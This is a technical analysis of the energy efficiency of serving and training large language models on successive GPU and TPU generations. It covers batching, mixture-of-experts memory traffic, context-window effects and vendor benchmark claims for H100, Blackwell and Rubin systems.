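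Small batches also save less memory traffic in a mixture-of-experts model than in a conventional one. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the probability that no token in a batch of B needs a particular expert as (1 − 1/s)ᴮ, where s is the ratio of total to active experts and each token's experts are assumed to be random. For 8 active experts out of 256 and a batch of 32, the probability is 36%, so the chip reads about 163 experts per layer, compared with 8 for a single request. The batch produces 32 times as many tokens but reads about 20 times as much expert data, so the data per token falls by only about a third. In a conventional model, the parameter data per token would fall by 97%.

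Measurements suggest that the formula understates the required batch. *FORGE* timed expert calculations on an H100 at FP8. The largest calculations in DeepSeek-V3.2 reached half of the chip's compute capacity only at about 512 tokens per expert, and the smaller ones in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model needed about 4,096. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) reports that a batch of 821 tokens gave most experts in a Qwen model fewer than 200 tokens each, while an A100 needs roughly 256 to 512 to work efficiently.

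Operators can get around the problem by spreading the experts over many chips and combining those chips' requests. On 64 chips, the 9,400 requests come to about 150 per chip. SemiAnalysis describes this approach for Kimi K2.5, which has 384 experts per layer. Each chip holds 96 experts in a group of 4 chips, but in a group of 16 it holds 24 and receives tokens for them from the whole group. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) concludes that large groups can bring expert layers up to the arithmetic intensity of conventional ones. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion, because the caches of so many requests have to share memory with the parameters. Whether a site can keep its chips busy therefore depends on the size of each cache and on whether enough users send requests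 at once.

A small operator may lose most of the benefit of a mixture of experts. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared OLMoE, which activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, with a conventional Llama model with 1 billion parameters. OLMoE used 9.2 times as much energy per token with one short request and 1.6 times as much with 16 longer requests. They ran each expert as a separate operation, which production software avoids, so the gap is probably smaller in commercial services.

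### Static and dynamic power

A chip uses energy even while it waits for data from memory. It draws static power whenever it is on, plus dynamic power that rises with activity in its arithmetic units and memory. A chip running a task that uses 60% of its arithmetic units therefore still draws its full static power.

Vellaisamy and colleagues estimated the static share of energy use by loading a model onto an H100 and measuring the chip's power draw before giving it any work. By this estimate, static power accounted for 61% of the energy used by a task too small to fill the chip and 28% for a task with heavy computation. Both tasks consisted mostly of prefill.

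*The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a power curve fitted to measurements of an H100 generating text. The curve gives about 300 watts for one request, 450 for 18 and 583 for 128, so serving 128 requests at once takes only 1.9 times as much power as serving one. The paper calls the 300 watts idle power, but this includes some dynamic power because the chip is already working on a request.

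Chung and colleagues measured how much energy batching saves. Their study, part of the ML.ENERGY project at the University of Michigan, covers 46 models, 7 tasks and 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. Three of the tasks are text-only (conversation, code completion and science questions), two add images or video to the input, and two generate images or video. For the language models, they varied the batch size and the number of GPUs, using vLLM, a common serving program. They waited until the batch was full, then divided the GPUs' energy use by the number of tokens generated. The results therefore describe GPUs under steady load and exclude periods of low demand.

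Different factors limit the three- to fivefold saving from larger batches, depending on the model. A Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters on one B200 gained little from batches larger than about 512, because the chip was nearly fully used. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, was still gaining from larger batches on eight B200s when memory ran out.

More memory can save energy even if it means running more chips. On a single H100, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B could serve only 64 requests at once. A second H100 raised the limit to 2,048 and cut the lowest energy per token by 68%. One B200 could already serve 3,072 requests, so a second one only added communication overhead between the chips.

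### The 1/W law

Chen and colleagues turned the effect of memory on batch size into a general rule. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a server accepts per request. According to their "1/W law", tokens per watt (tokens per second for each watt) halve whenever the window doubles. Here W is the window, and the derivation has three steps:

1. Requests that fit = memory left for caches ÷ (cache bytes per token × W). Doubling W halves the number of requests.
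2. Step time = time to read the parameters + time to read all the caches. With half as many caches, each twice as long, the step time does not change.
3. Tokens per second = requests ÷ step time. Each step produces one token per request, so output halves. If power stays the same, tokens per watt halve too.

An H100 with full memory reads all 80 gigabytes in each step, which takes about 24 milliseconds whether the memory holds many short requests or a few long ones.

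The law comes from a model, and Chen and colleagues ran no new hardware experiments. Their results for Llama 3.1 70B on H100s are:

| Window (tokens) | Requests | Tokens per second | Power of one chip (W) | Tokens per watt (2K = 100) | Exact halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 512 | 20,900 | 598 | 100 | 100 |
| 4K | 256 | 10,400 | 593 | 50 | 50 |
| 8K | 128 | 5,230 | 583 | 26 | 25 |
| 16K | 64 | 2,610 | 557 | 13 | 12.5 |
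| 32K | 32 | 1,310 | 507 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 64K | 16 | 650 | 435 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 128K | 8 | 325 | 369 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Chen and colleagues' own results depart from the law at long windows, although they write that it "is not approximate". Throughput halves with each doubling of the window, but power also falls because the chip has fewer requests to work on. The last doubling therefore cuts tokens per watt by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2. From 2K to 128K, tokens per watt fall 40-fold instead of 64-fold.

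The absolute values seem to be about eight times too high. Chen and colleagues report 17.6 tokens per second per watt at 4K, dividing 10,400 tokens per second by the 593 watts of one chip. But the model runs on a group of eight chips, each holding an eighth of the parameters and caches. One chip could not produce the 20,900 tokens per second reported at 2K, which would take 2.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, three times an H100's peak. Elsewhere the paper gives 413 watts for a whole group, which would be only 52 watts per chip, far below the 300 watts an H100 draws with one request. Dividing by the power of all eight chips would give about 2.2 tokens per second per watt at 4K. The ratios between rows still hold because every row has the same error.

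Measured energy per token changes in the direction the law predicts, but not always by the predicted amount. When Chung and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B on a B200, the largest batch was 128 requests for science questions and 512 for conversation. The law would predict four times as much energy per token for the science questions, but they measured 2.1 times as much. At the same batch size of 128, the longer science answers took 1.5 times as much energy per token as conversation. Raising the conversation batch from 128 to 512 reduced its energy per token by a further factor of 1.4. A batch of 512 is well above the B200's threshold of 281, so arithmetic was probably limiting the chip by then, and the extra requests no longer brought a proportional gain.

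Longer contexts also use more energy per token when the batch size stays the same. When Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with 16 requests and doubled the answer length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average energy per token rose 1.7-fold. Their software was less efficient than a commercial server's, so the ratio is more informative than the absolute energy figures.

### Better routing or newer chips?

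Chen and colleagues use the law to argue that operators can gain more from sorting requests by length than from buying new chips. In a record of conversations from Microsoft's Azure cloud, 89% of requests fit within 4K tokens. If every server accepts up to 64K, the model lets each group of H100s hold only 16 requests at a time. Sending short requests to servers with a small context window multiplies tokens per watt by 1.6, and an optimised version called FleetOpt multiplies them by 2.5. Replacing the H100s with B200s without changing the routing gives a factor of 1.7, and combining B200s with FleetOpt gives 4.25. On a second set of conversations, the factor is 2.2 for FleetOpt alone and again 1.7 for B200s alone.

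The routing gain depends on a server reserving memory for the full window even when a request is short. Singh explains that modern serving software avoids this through paging, which assigns memory in small blocks, typically 16 tokens each, as a request grows. Reserving memory in advance wastes 60 to 80% of the cache space, while paging wastes less than 4%. With paging, a server with a 64K window can hold many more than 16 requests of 4K each, so an operator would already have much of the benefit before sorting any requests. The law then applies to the actual length of requests rather than the maximum the server allows.

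The estimate for new chips is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues had no B200 power measurements, so they scaled up the H100's curve and put the error at 20%. In a separate comparison at 8K tokens, they assume that each H100 group holds 22 requests instead of 128, and the B200's advantage rises to 2.8. Their results therefore do not establish that routing beats new hardware. Routing is still worth trying first because it requires no new chips, but it helps less when many requests are long. In the AI agent workload that Chen and colleagues describe, 26% of requests exceed 8K tokens.

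### Compressed and sparse attention

Developers can also change the model so that long contexts use less memory. DeepSeek's latent attention stores one compressed record per token in each layer, instead of separate entries for groups of heads. Singh puts the cache of DeepSeek-V2 at 69 kilobytes per token, against 328 for Llama 3 70B. With the same memory for caches, a server could hold 4.7 times as many requests. Tokens per watt would start higher but still halve each time the context doubled.

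Latent attention also does more computation per byte read from memory, because all 128 heads use the same compressed record. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* found that this raises the arithmetic intensity of attention more than a hundredfold, close to the threshold of current chips at BF16. Attention can therefore keep the arithmetic units busy even during decode. In the paper's comparison, DeepSeek-R1 produced up to twice as many tokens per chip as Llama 4 Maverick, although it has 1.7 times as many parameters.

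Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only the parts most relevant to the next token. This saves bandwidth but not memory, so doubling the context still halves the number of requests that fit. But if each request reads a fixed number of tokens, fewer requests also make each step shorter, so throughput hardly changes as long as cache reading takes up most of the step. At very long contexts, only a few requests fit and the chip spends most of each step reading parameters, so throughput again halves with each doubling.

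Other methods save both memory and bandwidth by shrinking the cache itself, either by storing it in fewer bits or by deleting entries that seem unimportant. The speedup is larger for bigger batches. For Llama 3 70B with 128,000 tokens of context, Singh calculates that a 2-bit cache would make decode 1.25 times faster for one request and 4.8 times faster for a batch of 32. These methods can reduce quality, especially deletion. A model may do well on most tasks but fail when an answer depends on a passage whose entries were deleted.

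### What limits training instead

Training always has enough tokens to process together, but it spreads them over thousands of chips that must stay synchronized. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. The chips average their corrections before updating the parameters. To keep this exchange from adding time, the network has to finish it while the chips are still computing.

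The backward pass takes 4 operations per parameter for each token, and averaging moves about 4 bytes per parameter (2 to send a correction and 2 to receive the result). The chips avoid waiting if

4 × tokens per chip ÷ chip speed ≥ 4 ÷ network speed

For H100s in servers that exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second, each chip needs 990 trillion ÷ 400 billion = 2,475 tokens to stay busy. *GPUs for LLMs* gives this figure, and 5,625 for the B200, which computes 2.25 times as fast over the same network. A batch of 4 million tokens would therefore keep about 1,600 H100s or 700 B200s busy.

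Larger runs have to use bigger batches or split the model itself among the chips. One common way to split it is to give each group of chips a few consecutive layers, which reduces the data each server has to exchange. Connecting more chips by a fast internal network, as in the 72-chip racks of GB200s, also helps. The fast network matters most for mixtures of experts, because the chips have to send tokens to their experts and collect the results in every layer. According to SemiAnalysis, each chip can exchange data about 36 times as fast within a GB200 rack as over the network between B200 servers.

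The network and other parts of a cluster can change how much work identical chips do. SemiAnalysis found that H100s in one of Google Cloud's older types of cluster had 10% lower utilisation than average when training a conventional model of about 70 billion parameters, and 15 to 20% lower when training a mixture of experts. A slow network could explain the larger loss, since a mixture of experts requires more communication between chips, but other differences between the clusters could also have contributed.

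Even with a fast network, a synchronised group of training chips can go only as fast as its slowest chip. If one chip takes 10% longer over a step, the others draw static power while they wait. Serving has the same problem within a group of chips that share a model. Chung and colleagues observed these delays when some chips received much longer requests than others. But a serving site usually runs many separate copies of a model, so a slow chip delays only its own group.

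Training also repeats some arithmetic to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. For a large model with a batch of 4 million tokens, these could take up 84 terabytes, according to How To Scale Your Model. Developers therefore store only some of the results and recalculate the rest. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Utilisation counts only the 6 that the model requires, so in that case it could not exceed 75%, even if the chips were never idle.

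A failed chip, like a slow one, holds up more work in training than in serving because the chips in a training run are synchronised. When one fails, the whole run usually has to stop and restart from its last saved state. Suppose each chip failed once in five years on average. A run on 1,000 chips would then stop about every 44 hours, and one on 100,000 chips about every 26 minutes. If each stop wasted three minutes on lost work and restarting, the smaller run would lose about 0.1% of its time and the larger one about 10%. Most chips would stay switched on during those minutes, so the site would keep drawing power without making progress on the model.

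## How many more tokens does a megawatt yield on newer chips?

In controlled tests, a B200 typically generates about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule as an H100. Nvidia has published gains per megawatt of 10, 30 and 50 times for its newer systems, and a millionfold gain over six generations. The 1.5-times figure comes from tests on up to eight chips, with a minimum speed of 4 to 20 tokens per second for each user. Most of Nvidia's figures come from racks of 72 chips running very large models, at speeds where the older system can serve very few users.

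### Tests on single servers

Chung and colleagues gave both chips the same deadline. For each model and task, they set a maximum for the median time between tokens: 50, 100 or 250 milliseconds, which means at least 20, 10 or 4 tokens per second for each user. They then compared the configurations of H100s and B200s that met the deadline with the least energy. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, and the median saving was 35%:

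1 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = 1.54 times as many tokens per joule

The data sheets imply about the same gain. From the H100 to the B200, BF16 speed per rated watt rose 1.6-fold and memory bandwidth per watt rose 1.7-fold. BF16 was the default format in these tests, so the B200 rarely benefited from its FP4 speed.

Results for single models vary far more. The B200's largest energy saving was 82%, or 5.6 times as many tokens per joule, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answering science questions. At BF16, this model takes up 470 of the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s, which probably kept their batches small.

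In its worst result, the B200 used more energy than the H100s, but Chung and colleagues give two incompatible figures for the difference. In their summary, they write that the B200 used 53% more energy. In their example, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and a 50-millisecond deadline, two H100s used 53% less energy than one B200, so the B200 used 113% more. The B200 therefore produced either 0.65 or 0.47 times as many tokens per joule as the H100s. The H100s were more efficient because two chips shared the work of each step and could process 128 requests within the deadline, while the single B200 could process only 64. Eight H100s also beat two B200s by 33% on an FP8 version of the 235-billion-parameter model. With looser deadlines, the B200 could use larger batches and was more efficient than the H100.

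Better memory alone can also make a chip more energy-efficient. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared the H100 with the 600-watt H200, which has faster memory. With conventional models, the H200 used 16 to 39% less energy per token, so it produced 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens per joule. The largest saving came with a single request to Llama 3.2 3B, where energy fell from 6.7 to 4.1 joules per token.

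For mixture-of-experts models, the results ranged from a 34% energy saving for a Qwen model to a 22% increase for OLMoE. Each answer was only ten tokens long, so reading the prompt and starting up accounted for much of the energy. The two chips were also in different servers with different processors, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

### Throughput against interactivity

For larger systems, the gain depends heavily on interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives. An operator can serve many users slowly or a few quickly. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising interactivity about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut a chip's total throughput about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

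Benchmark teams therefore publish a curve of tokens per second per megawatt against interactivity, the speed at which each user receives tokens. At each interactivity, they look for the configuration with the highest throughput by varying the batch size, the number of chips that share a copy of the model, and the split between prefill and decode chips. They then divide that throughput by power. The curve slopes down because faster service requires smaller batches, and it ends at the highest speed the system can reach.

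A newer system's curve usually lies higher and extends to higher speeds. Its gain at a given speed is its throughput divided by the older system's. At low speeds, both systems run large batches, and the gain mostly reflects differences in their arithmetic and memory. Near the older system's top speed, its throughput is so low that even moderate throughput from the newer one is many times higher. Beyond that speed, the ratio is undefined because the older system cannot run that fast. A claim of "up to" some multiple gives the ratio at the speed where it is largest.

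Software also affects where a curve ends. The program TileRT keeps one continuous operation running on the chip instead of launching thousands of small ones for each token. In SemiAnalysis's tests, it served GLM-5, an open Chinese model, at 340 tokens per second on eight B200s. The previous record was 181, on a rack of GB300s, a newer chip. TileRT handles only one request at a time, so it processed 160 tokens per second per chip, counting input and output. The GB300s processed about 240 per chip while serving each user at 154 tokens per second.

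### One pair of systems, two ratios

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark suite called InferenceX. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* lists costs for DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, running at FP8 on both systems. Each request has about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The costs reveal the throughput:

tokens per hour per chip = hourly cost of the chip ÷ cost per token

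At 54 tokens per second per user, a GB200 costs $1.86 an hour, or $0.082 per million tokens, so it must process 22.7 million tokens an hour, or 6,300 a second. SemiAnalysis puts site power at 1.87 kilowatts per GB200, which gives 3.4 million tokens per second per megawatt, counting both input and output. An H100 costs $1.17 an hour, or $0.59 per million tokens, and needs 1.37 kilowatts, so the same calculation gives 0.40 million tokens per second per megawatt.

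| Tokens/s per user | GB200 (million tokens/s per MW) | H100 (million tokens/s per MW) | GB200 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 3.37 | 0.40 | 8.4 |
| 77 | 3.04 | 0.16 | 19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.11 | 23 |

The GB200's advantage nearly triples between the first row and the last because the H100's throughput falls by 73%, while the GB200's falls by a quarter. Different power figures would change all three ratios by the same factor, so the pattern would stay the same.

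Even the smallest ratio is much larger than the 1.5 that Chung and colleagues found for the B200, although a GB200 chip is only slightly faster than a B200. One likely reason is model size. At FP8, DeepSeek R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold, so each copy has to span at least two servers and exchange data over the slower network between them. A single GB200 rack can hold many copies of the model. The lowest speed in the table is also more than twice the speed required by the strictest deadline that Chung and colleagues set.

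Racks don't outperform smaller servers on every model. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports that eight-chip servers of B200s and B300s delivered more tokens per dollar than racks of GB200s and GB300s when running one 432-billion-parameter model. That model lacked well-tuned software for spreading the work across a whole rack.

An operator with a mix of traffic gets a gain between the extremes. Suppose a megawatt of H100s spends half its power on users at 54 tokens per second and half on users at 100. GB200s could serve the same traffic with

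500 kW ÷ 8.4 + 500 kW ÷ 23 = 81 kW

or about a twelfth of the power. In this example, the H100s spend half their power on the fast users but produce only about a fifth of their tokens for them.

### Rubin against Blackwell

In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave published the first measurements of Rubin chips serving a language model. It reported that Rubin chips produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as GB200s when running DeepSeek R1 at the same interactivity. Both systems used FP4, separate chips for prefill and decode, and experts spread across many chips. They also used multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens and checks them in one step.

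Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's results with their own InferenceX measurements of the Blackwell systems. They counted only output tokens and divided by the site power of all chips, including those used for prefill. The tenfold gain appears at 150 tokens per second per user, and only against GB200 software from 2025. Against GB300s with software from July 2026, the gain is much smaller over most of the range:

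| Tokens/s per user | Rubin ÷ GB200 (2025 software) | Rubin ÷ GB300 (July 2026 software) |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | under 3 | about 2 |
| 150 | about 10 | between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | about 6 | about 4 |
| 300 | GB200 too slow | 5.4 |
| 350 | GB200 too slow | GB300 too slow |

The gain over the GB300 stays near 2 up to 100 tokens per second. It rises to about 4 near 200, shrinks, then jumps to 5.4 at 300, where the GB300's curve ends. Ibarra and colleagues attribute the 5.4 to the GB200 in their introduction, but their results show that the GB200 cannot reach that speed.

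At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin delivered 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt, enough for about 320 users at once. Its 5.4-fold advantage over the GB300 implies about 17,900 for the older chip, enough for about 60 users. At 350 tokens per second per user, Rubin delivered 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt, enough for about 200 users. That throughput and the cost figures for the same speed ($3.57 per chip-hour and $4.18 per million tokens) imply that SemiAnalysis allows 3.36 kilowatts of site power per Rubin chip, or about 300 chips per megawatt.

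A comparison of systems running today's software, which shows a two- to fourfold gain at most speeds, is the right one for deciding what to install now. The 2025 figures are reasonable for comparing generations at the same age, because Rubin's software was also at an early stage. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin to improve as Blackwell did.

Their cost comparison gives a rough idea of how much GB200 software improved. At 200 tokens per second per user, Rubin was 5 times cheaper per token than the GB200 was in 2025, but only 3 times cheaper than the GB200 was in July 2026. The GB200's hourly cost is the same for both dates, so the same chips must have been producing about 1.7 times as many tokens by July 2026.

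Other software gains have been larger. Eassa reports in *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x* that updates to Nvidia's serving software made GB200s up to 5 times faster in four months on work that needs quick replies. Nvidia reports a gain of up to 2.7 times in six months on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, using the same GB300 systems and power. A site's output can therefore rise a lot after it opens, with the same chips and electricity supply.

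CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack with single questions rather than long sessions. Ibarra and colleagues say the choice of DeepSeek R1 probably favoured Blackwell, because Rubin's extra memory bandwidth matters more for models with trillions of parameters.

Later MLPerf results also show modest gains where speed per user matters less. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that Rubin reached up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300 in September 2026. A Rubin chip has 1.3 to 1.6 times the rated power of a GB300, so the gain per rated watt is up to 2.3 to 2.9 times. For DeepSeek R1, Nvidia's *AI Inference* lists totals of 1.18 million tokens per second on 72 Rubins and 2.71 million on 288 GB300s. Rubin is therefore about 1.75 times as fast per chip, but only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast per rated watt. The gain is probably smaller here because the test rewards total throughput, which lets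 the GB300 run large batches.

### Agent work

An AI agent's context grows with every step, so it places different demands on a system than a short conversation does. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, including the pauses while tools run. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier steps, so a system with enough memory can reuse its KV cache, while a system with less memory has to process the text again or fetch the cache from slower storage.

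Nvidia ran this benchmark on Rubin in August 2026 and reported up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 160 tokens per second per user. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports that the GB300 stayed below 180 tokens per second in this test, while Rubin reached about 280, so the comparison is close to the GB300's limit. Rubin has only about 1.7 times the GB300's memory bandwidth per rated watt, so most of the 30-fold gain must come from the GB300 serving so few users at that speed. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, notes that SemiAnalysis had yet to review the result, and that the result leaves out the Rubin system's main processors, which run an agent's tools.

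The newest comparison uses Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In November, Nvidia (2026) reported that a newer system delivered more than ten times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt in MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark that includes coding and office tasks. Both systems had to deliver at least 50 tokens per second per user, counting the wait for the first token. Including that wait makes the measure stricter than ordinary interactivity. A 400-token answer that starts after four seconds and then arrives at 100 tokens per second averages only 50 tokens per second.

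Nvidia gives enough detail to recalculate the ratio:

| | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens/s per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Total tokens/s | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power (kW) | 60 | 100.9 |
| Tokens/s per kW | 37 | 410 |

The gain is 11-fold. The GB300s handled one request per chip, while the Rubins handled 32 per chip. The GB300s were 12% faster than required, so they might have been able to handle a few more requests. MLCommons, the body that runs MLPerf, had verified the GB300 results, but the Rubin results were still provisional.

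The power figures seem to favour the GB300. The Rubin system's figure is 3.15 kilowatts per chip, which matches Nvidia's planning figure for a whole rack divided by the number of chips. The GB300's is 1.25 kilowatts per chip, less than Nvidia's 1.4-kilowatt rating for the chip alone. Rubin was 28 times as fast per chip, so using the chips' rated power instead would give a gain of 17 to 22 times per megawatt.

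The GB300's low score may partly reflect immature software. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reported that chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, running its own software, served Kimi K3 more cheaply than GB300s when a complete answer took 40 to 60 seconds. Better software for the GB300 rack might therefore narrow Rubin's lead.

### Nvidia's comparisons with Hopper

In February 2026, Eassa wrote that GB300 systems deliver up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives the model as DeepSeek R1, and the gain applies to work that needs quick replies. Hopper chips have no FP4 arithmetic, so the comparison is probably between FP4 on GB300 and FP8 on Hopper.

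TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) instead describes the 50 as the product of ten times the speed per user and five times the throughput per megawatt. By that account, a site would produce only five times as many tokens with the same power, however fast they reach each user. Nvidia's later results support Eassa's version. In August 2026 the company reported up to 40 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 on the InferenceX test of DeepSeek R1.

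A maximum gain of 40 or 50 times is plausible, given that the GB200 already yields 23 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H100 at 100 tokens per second, with both at FP8. But the maximum is a poor guide to ordinary service, since the GB200's lead is only 8 times at 54 tokens per second.

The gain can depend as much on the model as on the speed. On the agent benchmark, Nvidia reports that the GB300 beats the H200 by up to 15 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. At about 4.25 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up roughly 1,490 gigabytes, but a server of eight H200s holds only 1,128, so the model has to span several servers. Quilici and colleagues add that developers had not focused on tuning the model's software for Hopper. Much of the 80-fold gain may therefore be specific to this model.

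DeepSeek V4 Pro is a better match for the older chips. Quilici and colleagues found that H200s can serve it to a small number of users at once, at a cost per token competitive with that of B200s running the same software. The H200s fall behind under heavier load because they lack memory for more caches.

Multiplying Nvidia's gains across chip generations can give a wrong result. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 beats the H200 by up to 15 times, and Rubin beats the GB300 by up to 30 times. These maxima may occur at different speeds, so they do not imply that Rubin is 450 times better than the H200.

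Measurements also differ in which chips' power they count. InferenceX normally divides output tokens by the power of the decode chips alone, although Ibarra and colleagues corrected for this in their Rubin comparison. Leaving out prefill chips favours systems that have many of them. If a third of a rack's chips did prefill, counting their power would reduce the rack's gain from 40-fold to 27-fold over a server whose chips handle both prefill and decode.

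Cooling can add a smaller difference. Nvidia gives a ratio of total site power to the power used for computing of 1.25 for Blackwell and 1.1 for Rubin. Using both figures would raise Rubin's output per megawatt by 14%.

Nvidia's largest claim is a millionfold increase in inference throughput per megawatt across six chip generations, stated without the model, number format or speed per user. Six generations span 10 to 12 years if each lasts about two years. At Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year, peak 16-bit performance per watt would rise 30- to 60-fold in that time. Smaller number formats, faster networks, better software and the choice of test would have to account for the remaining factor of at least 17,000. The millionfold figure is therefore unsuitable for estimating what a site gains by replacing its chips.

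The next table lists the main comparisons. A dash means Nvidia gives no number in its text, and "reserved" means provisioned power.

| Comparison | Gain | Model | Number format | Tokens/s per user | Software date | Power counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 ÷ H100 | 1.5 (median) | Many | Mostly BF16 | At least 4, 10 or 20 | About 2025 | Chips only, measured |
| GB200 ÷ H100 | 8 to 23 | DeepSeek R1 | FP8 | 54 to 100 | Mid-2026 | Site, estimated |
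| Rubin ÷ GB300 | 2 to 5.4 | DeepSeek R1 | FP4 | Up to 300 | July 2026 | Site, reserved |
| Rubin ÷ GB200 | 10 | DeepSeek R1 | FP4 | 150 | July 2026 and 2025 | Site, reserved |
| Rubin ÷ GB300 | 11 | Kimi K3, agents | Probably FP4 | At least 50, with initial wait | November 2026 | Reserved |
| Rubin ÷ GB300 | Up to 30 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents | Probably FP4 and FP8 | 160 | August 2026 | Reserved |
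| GB300 ÷ H200 | Up to 15 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents | FP4 and FP8 against FP8 | – | August 2026 | Reserved |
| GB300 ÷ H200 | Up to 80 | Kimi K3, agents | Probably FP4 against FP8 | – | August 2026 | Reserved |
| GB300 ÷ H200 | Up to 40 | DeepSeek R1 | Probably FP4 against FP8 | – | August 2026 | Site, perhaps decode chips only |
| GB300 ÷ Hopper | Up to 50 | DeepSeek R1 | Probably FP4 against FP8 | – ("low latency") | February 2026 | Site, perhaps decode chips only |
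| Six generations | 1,000,000 | – | – | – | – | Per megawatt |

### Google and AMD chips

Comparisons between companies are scarcer. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that in the April 2026 MLPerf round, Google submitted no results for Ironwood, its latest TPU, and AMD submitted none for DeepSeek R1. Most of the evidence therefore comes from SemiAnalysis.

Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first outside measurements of Ironwood in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, at FP8 on all chips. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second per chip, 5% more than a B200. At 100 tokens per second per user, it processed about 14% fewer than a B200, judging by their cost figures. Ironwood would therefore yield more tokens per megawatt at both speeds if each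 chip needed less than about 86% of the site power of a B200. The tests leave out separate prefill chips and multi-token prediction, which Google's public software did not yet fully support. They also leave out FP4, which only the B200 supports of the two.

AMD's results depend heavily on the model and the software. On the agent benchmark with GLM 5.3, at 130 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 17,187 tokens per second per GB300 and 9,599 per AMD MI355X. To match the GB300 per megawatt, an MI355X would have to use 56% as much site power as a GB300, or about 1.2 kilowatts. With Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens per second per user, Quilici and colleagues found Nvidia's chips more than 20 times better than AMD's when both ran SGLang, a common serving program.

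These rankings can change within days. AMD's MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro until 21 August 2026, when an update to vLLM put the B200 ahead. In SGLang, a change to how the software alternates between prefill and decode raised output throughput by 141%, but it also lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. The change would look like a pure gain on a chart of throughput against ordinary interactivity, which excludes that wait.

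## How much training does a megawatt yield on older and newer chips?

With H100s, a megawatt of site power can train a 175-billion-parameter model on about 275,000 tokens per second at BF16, or about 407,000 at FP8, based on SemiAnalysis estimates of 3.63 and 2.46 joules per token. Newer chips do better, but the gains are much smaller than for serving. In MLPerf tests from November 2026, each Rubin chip trained seven models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a GB300, but its rated power is also 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. Almost all the results for recent chips include training times but not energy use, so most comparisons per watt have to rely on rated power.

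### Joules per trained token

SemiAnalysis's H100 training benchmarks, published in August 2025, ran on Nvidia's own cluster with Nvidia's training software. SemiAnalysis estimated the power drawn by the chips, processors, network and storage, then added the cooling and conversion losses of a typical rented data centre, so the table gives estimated energy use at the electricity meter. The last two columns are calculated from those joules, assuming six operations per parameter for each token.

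| Model | H100s | Format | Utilisation | Joules per token | Tokens/s per MW | Useful FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 128 | BF16 | 54% | 3.63 | 275,000 | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| GPT-3 175B | 128 | FP8 | 39.5% | 2.46 | 407,000 | 4.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Llama 3 405B | 2,304 | BF16 | 54% | 8.8 | 114,000 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | FP8 | 38.1% | 1.14 | 877,000 | 3.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | FP8 | 35.5% | 1.22 | 818,000 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |

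SemiAnalysis gives the energy for Llama 3 70B in years of household electricity use, converted here to joules. The Llama models do slightly less useful work per joule by this count because the six-operation rule leaves out attention. Attention took up more of the chips' time for the Llama models because they trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, compared with 2,048 for GPT-3.

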